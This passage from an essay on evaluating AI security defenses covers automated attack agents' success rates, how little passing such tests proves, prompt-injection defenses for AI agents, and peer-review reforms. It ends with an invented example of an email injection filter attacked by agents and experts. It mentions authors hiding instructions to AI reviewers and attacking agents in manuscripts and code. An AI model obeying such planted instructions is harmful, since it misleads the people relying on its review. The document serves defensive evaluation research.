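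| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The score on real defenses more than doubled between Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4, while the score on teaching versions barely changed. Newer models seem to have improved mainly at handling messy code.

These scores are old. In March 2026, the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. Coding agents have improved greatly since that model's release, so 37% is best read as a minimum for what a conference could achieve now. *Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that AI agents designed stronger attacks on language models than over 30 earlier published methods, and proposes such testing as the minimum for evaluating defenses.

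The attacks in the March 2025 experiments also cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. At the higher price, a conference could test 500 submissions for $1,870, though people would still have to run the system and check its results.

An automated attacker also has the advantage over an AI reviewer that anyone can check its successes. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. They warn that AI reviewers can look more reliable in fixed tests than they are once authors learn to adapt to them. Researchers have already found instructions to AI reviewers hidden in public manuscripts. Authors could similarly hide instructions to an attacking agent in their code. This could make the attack fail, but it couldn't produce a false break, because anyone can measure the changes to the images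 and run the model on them.

Reviewers can check the images and still not know whether the agent attacked the right defense. Carlini, Rando and their colleagues caution that a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't prove a defense is broken, since they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of the method. A defense's authors should therefore see the attack and have a chance to reply before reviewers rely on it.

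### Why passing an automated test proves little

An agent can fail to break a defense for reasons unrelated to security. In the March 2025 tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. A conference that treated this result as evidence of security would have rewarded designers for using old software.

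Some arithmetic shows how little a pass is worth. Suppose 80% of submitted defenses have a serious flaw, the agent breaks 37% of the flawed ones, and it never breaks a sound one. Then the chance that a defense is flawed even though it passed is

0.8 × 0.63 / (0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2) ≈ 72%

Surviving the test lowers the estimated chance that a defense is flawed only from 80% to 72%. If the agent could break 90% of flawed defenses, the estimate would fall to 29%, which is much more useful but still far from proof that the defense works. The 80% is an assumption, and the real share of flawed defenses could be higher or lower.

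There is even less evidence for AI agents that face prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) calls research on automated attacks against these agents underdeveloped and cites a large competition in which attacks often failed to transfer between open models and the leading commercial ones. A designer who tests a commercial model with attacks developed on an open one may therefore see a low success rate that is not due to the defense.

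A defense paper can omit a failed attack from its main results. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, tried AutoDojo with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it did little better than the original fixed attacks. The paper left AutoDojo out of its reported adaptive tests because it put too little pressure on the defense. An appendix discloses this and says it applies only to that attack and model, which is more than many papers do. But someone who read only the main results would not learn that the attack had been tried.

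Authors should report every attack they tried, including those that failed, and say why they think those attacks failed. AutoAdvExBench's results page is a good example, because readers can open the log of each attempt and see whether the agent met a strong defense or just got stuck.

The test would also lose value over time. If every conference ran the same agent, authors would run it beforehand and adjust their defenses until they passed, and the adaptive attack would gradually become a static one. For this reason, Nasr's team warns against treating automated attacks as a target. Organizers could change the agent each year and keep part of it private until the deadline, though this would make failures harder for authors to reproduce.

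### A reviewer who tries to break the defense

Conferences could also assign one reviewer to attack each defense. That reviewer might find a weakness that the paper's description of its own attack doesn't reveal, such as a bug in the code or an attack that optimizes the wrong quantity. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Outsiders have repeatedly broken defenses that both the designers and the reviewers believed in, often with simple methods.

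Having reviewers attack submitted defenses is manageable only if the conference waits for the first reviews and tests only the papers likely to be accepted. Suppose 30 of 200 defense papers look likely to be accepted. At 40 hours each, attacking all 200 would take 8,000 hours, while attacking the 30 would take 1,200. An agent could prepare the code first, so that the reviewer spends most of the 40 hours on the attack.

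The strongest objection to having reviewers attack defenses is that few people can do it well. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that conferences can fix peer review in advance, because reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks, and are too few for the number of submissions. An attacking reviewer who gives up after an hour could do harm if the paper then claims that its defense survived an expert attack.

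The conference could credit reviewers who attack a defense by publishing their accounts alongside the paper, with the hours spent and the methods tried. This would give reviewers a reason to work hard and let readers judge how strongly a failed attack supports the defense.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want to focus on correcting papers after publication. They propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR create a track for peer-reviewed papers that challenge earlier work, including work whose numbers are reproducible but whose conclusion is wrong. For AI defenses, the track must cover such cases because rerunning a weak attack usually gives the same reassuring number, even if a stronger attack would break the defense.

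A conference track for critiques of papers would be modeled on the track NeurIPS created for datasets and benchmarks when it decided that the main track gave people too little reason to work on them. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct and constructive, whether it concerns a central claim, and how much it changes the field's understanding. The criticized authors could respond during review, and each accepted critique would link to the paper it concerns.

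The track would reward work that currently earns little credit. According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. A company might rely for years on a defense that an expert broke in an afternoon and never wrote up. In a similar case, a researcher found that the designers of a new model-training method had compared it with a badly tuned alternative, but he posted the finding only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

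Schaeffer's team admits that much of its evidence is anecdotal. One of the few numbers it gives is that a critique published in a peer-reviewed online journal has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples that it criticizes. The gap suggests that many readers never see the critique, but original papers usually attract more citations than comments on them, even when the comments are right.

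Some researchers think the main tracks are enough for refutations, since they already accept important ones. Others fear petty or hostile submissions. The most serious worry is that refutations can be wrong. The researchers who attacked Fort and Lakshminarayanan's image defense later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer's team uses this case to argue for strict review with several rounds of exchange between the two sides.

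One proposed criterion, favoring critiques of influential papers, could exclude a break of an obscure defense even if a hospital or bank depends on that defense. A short format for confirmed breaks, with no requirement that they change anyone's view of the field, would fill this gap. NeurIPS's new track for reproducibility papers comes close, although the papers appear in a separate journal.

### Notices on the original paper

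A refutation helps only the readers who find it. The simplest remedy is a notice on the original paper's page that links to the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues write that journals already do this, but the largest machine-learning conferences have no regular way to attach such a notice.

One example from outside security is the 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. The paper has almost 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results weren't reproducible, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from around the internet.

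Marking broken defenses would take little technical work. It is harder to decide what counts as a break, and somebody has to do that years after the program chairs have moved on. Many cases should be easy, since the designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's group broke in 2020 confirmed the results. The conference could mark those as "confirmed by the authors" and the rest as "disputed," with links to both sides. The organizers could apply either label without rerunning anything. They would only need to check that the attack stays within the defense's threat model and that the authors have had time to answer.

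### What the result does not support

Reviewing norms could also require authors to state in the abstract what their result doesn't show about a deployed system. Marketing staff and journalists often work from the abstract, so a limitation stated there is less likely to be dropped from a product page or news story.

Two sentences in the Spotlighting paper's abstract would have been enough to qualify its "below 2%" result: "We tested three 2023 models on synthetic documents that all carried the same kind of injection. We did not test attackers who adapt to the defense." Anyone quoting the figure from the abstract would then have seen these limits beside it.

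Requiring papers to state the limits of their evaluations would take the least effort of these proposals, but it is perhaps also the easiest to evade. Authors may write only that "further research is needed." Reviewers should insist that the statement name a specific attacker, model or setting that the team did not test. Companies could still leave the statement out when they cite the paper, but a customer who looked up the paper would notice the omission at once.

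### Would stricter rules discourage defense research?

Students might sensibly choose to write attack papers if their defenses had to survive an expert attack before publication, though nobody seems to have measured this. Youqian Zhang has argued that the field already judges defenses more harshly than attacks. The burden is heavier for language model defenses, which Rando and colleagues consider harder to evaluate.

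If conferences reject every defense that somebody can partly break, they will reject nearly all of them, including some with good ideas. Designers might then post their work as preprints or turn it into products without any review.

But lenient rules also drive people away. A researcher can lose a year building on a defense that never worked. Schaeffer's team says this mostly hurts early-career researchers, who find it harder to tell solid results from flawed ones and may blame themselves when they can't reproduce a famous paper.

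The best compromise is to require more evidence for stronger claims. A team that presents an interesting idea and shows that it stops some known attacks should be able to publish without a month of expert attacks, but a team that says its defense is secure or ready for customers should have to show much more. Reviewers would also have to accept honest partial results. If the designers' own attack cuts robust accuracy from 80% to 45%, reporting that result makes the paper more useful, and lowering its score for that reason encourages other teams to attack their own defenses less hard.

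### One submission, step by step

In an invented example, a team submits a paper on a filter that removes prompt injections from emails before an AI assistant reads them. The team claims in the abstract that the filter "cuts attack success to 1% and makes assistants safe to deploy." To test it, the team replays 200 injections from a public benchmark and reports no adaptive attack.

1. **Read the claim.** The threat model says that the attacker can send emails but doesn't know about the filter. A reviewer objects that attackers will find out, and the authors agree to assume that they know.
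2. **Check the test.** The authors run the 200 injections without the filter, and 60 of them (30%) succeed. The test can therefore measure something. The assistant completes 72% of ordinary tasks without the filter and 68% with it.
3. **Run an automated attacker.** It gets 50 attempts on each of 80 scenarios. Without the filter it succeeds at least once in 72 scenarios (90%), and with the filter in 20 (25%). The authors include the logs.
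4. **Compare with a strong baseline.** A defense that limits which tools the assistant can use holds the same attacker to 8 scenarios (10%), but the assistant completes only 55% of ordinary tasks. The authors drop the word "best" from their title.
5. **Let an expert try.** A reviewer with the full code spends 40 hours on the same 80 scenarios and succeeds in all of them without the filter and in 48 (60%) with it.

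Each result allows a different claim:

| Evidence | Attack success, without → with the filter | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 30% → 1% | The filter blocks nearly all of these 200 known injections on this model |
| Automated attacker, 50 attempts per scenario | 90% → 25% | The filter makes this attacker less successful at this budget |
| Expert with the code, 40 hours | 100% → 60% | The filter hinders a skilled attacker but often fails to stop one |
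| A year of open testing | Not yet known | Named teams tried these methods, and the best of them succeeded this often |
| Test of one company's finished assistant | Not yet known | This version, with these tools and settings, resisted these attackers on this date |

No row justifies the claim "safe to deploy." The last row comes closest, and only the company can supply that evidence, because the damage from a successful injection depends on what its assistant can do.

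The committee accepts the paper with a new abstract, which gives the 25% and the 60% next to the 1% and notes that the team did not test assistants that can make payments. Eight months later, an outside group uses the released command to attack the filter and succeeds in 74 of the 80 scenarios. The authors confirm the result within a week, and the conference puts a notice on the paper's page. The abstract's claim about the automated attacker is still true, but a company that installed the filter now knows it needs another safeguard.
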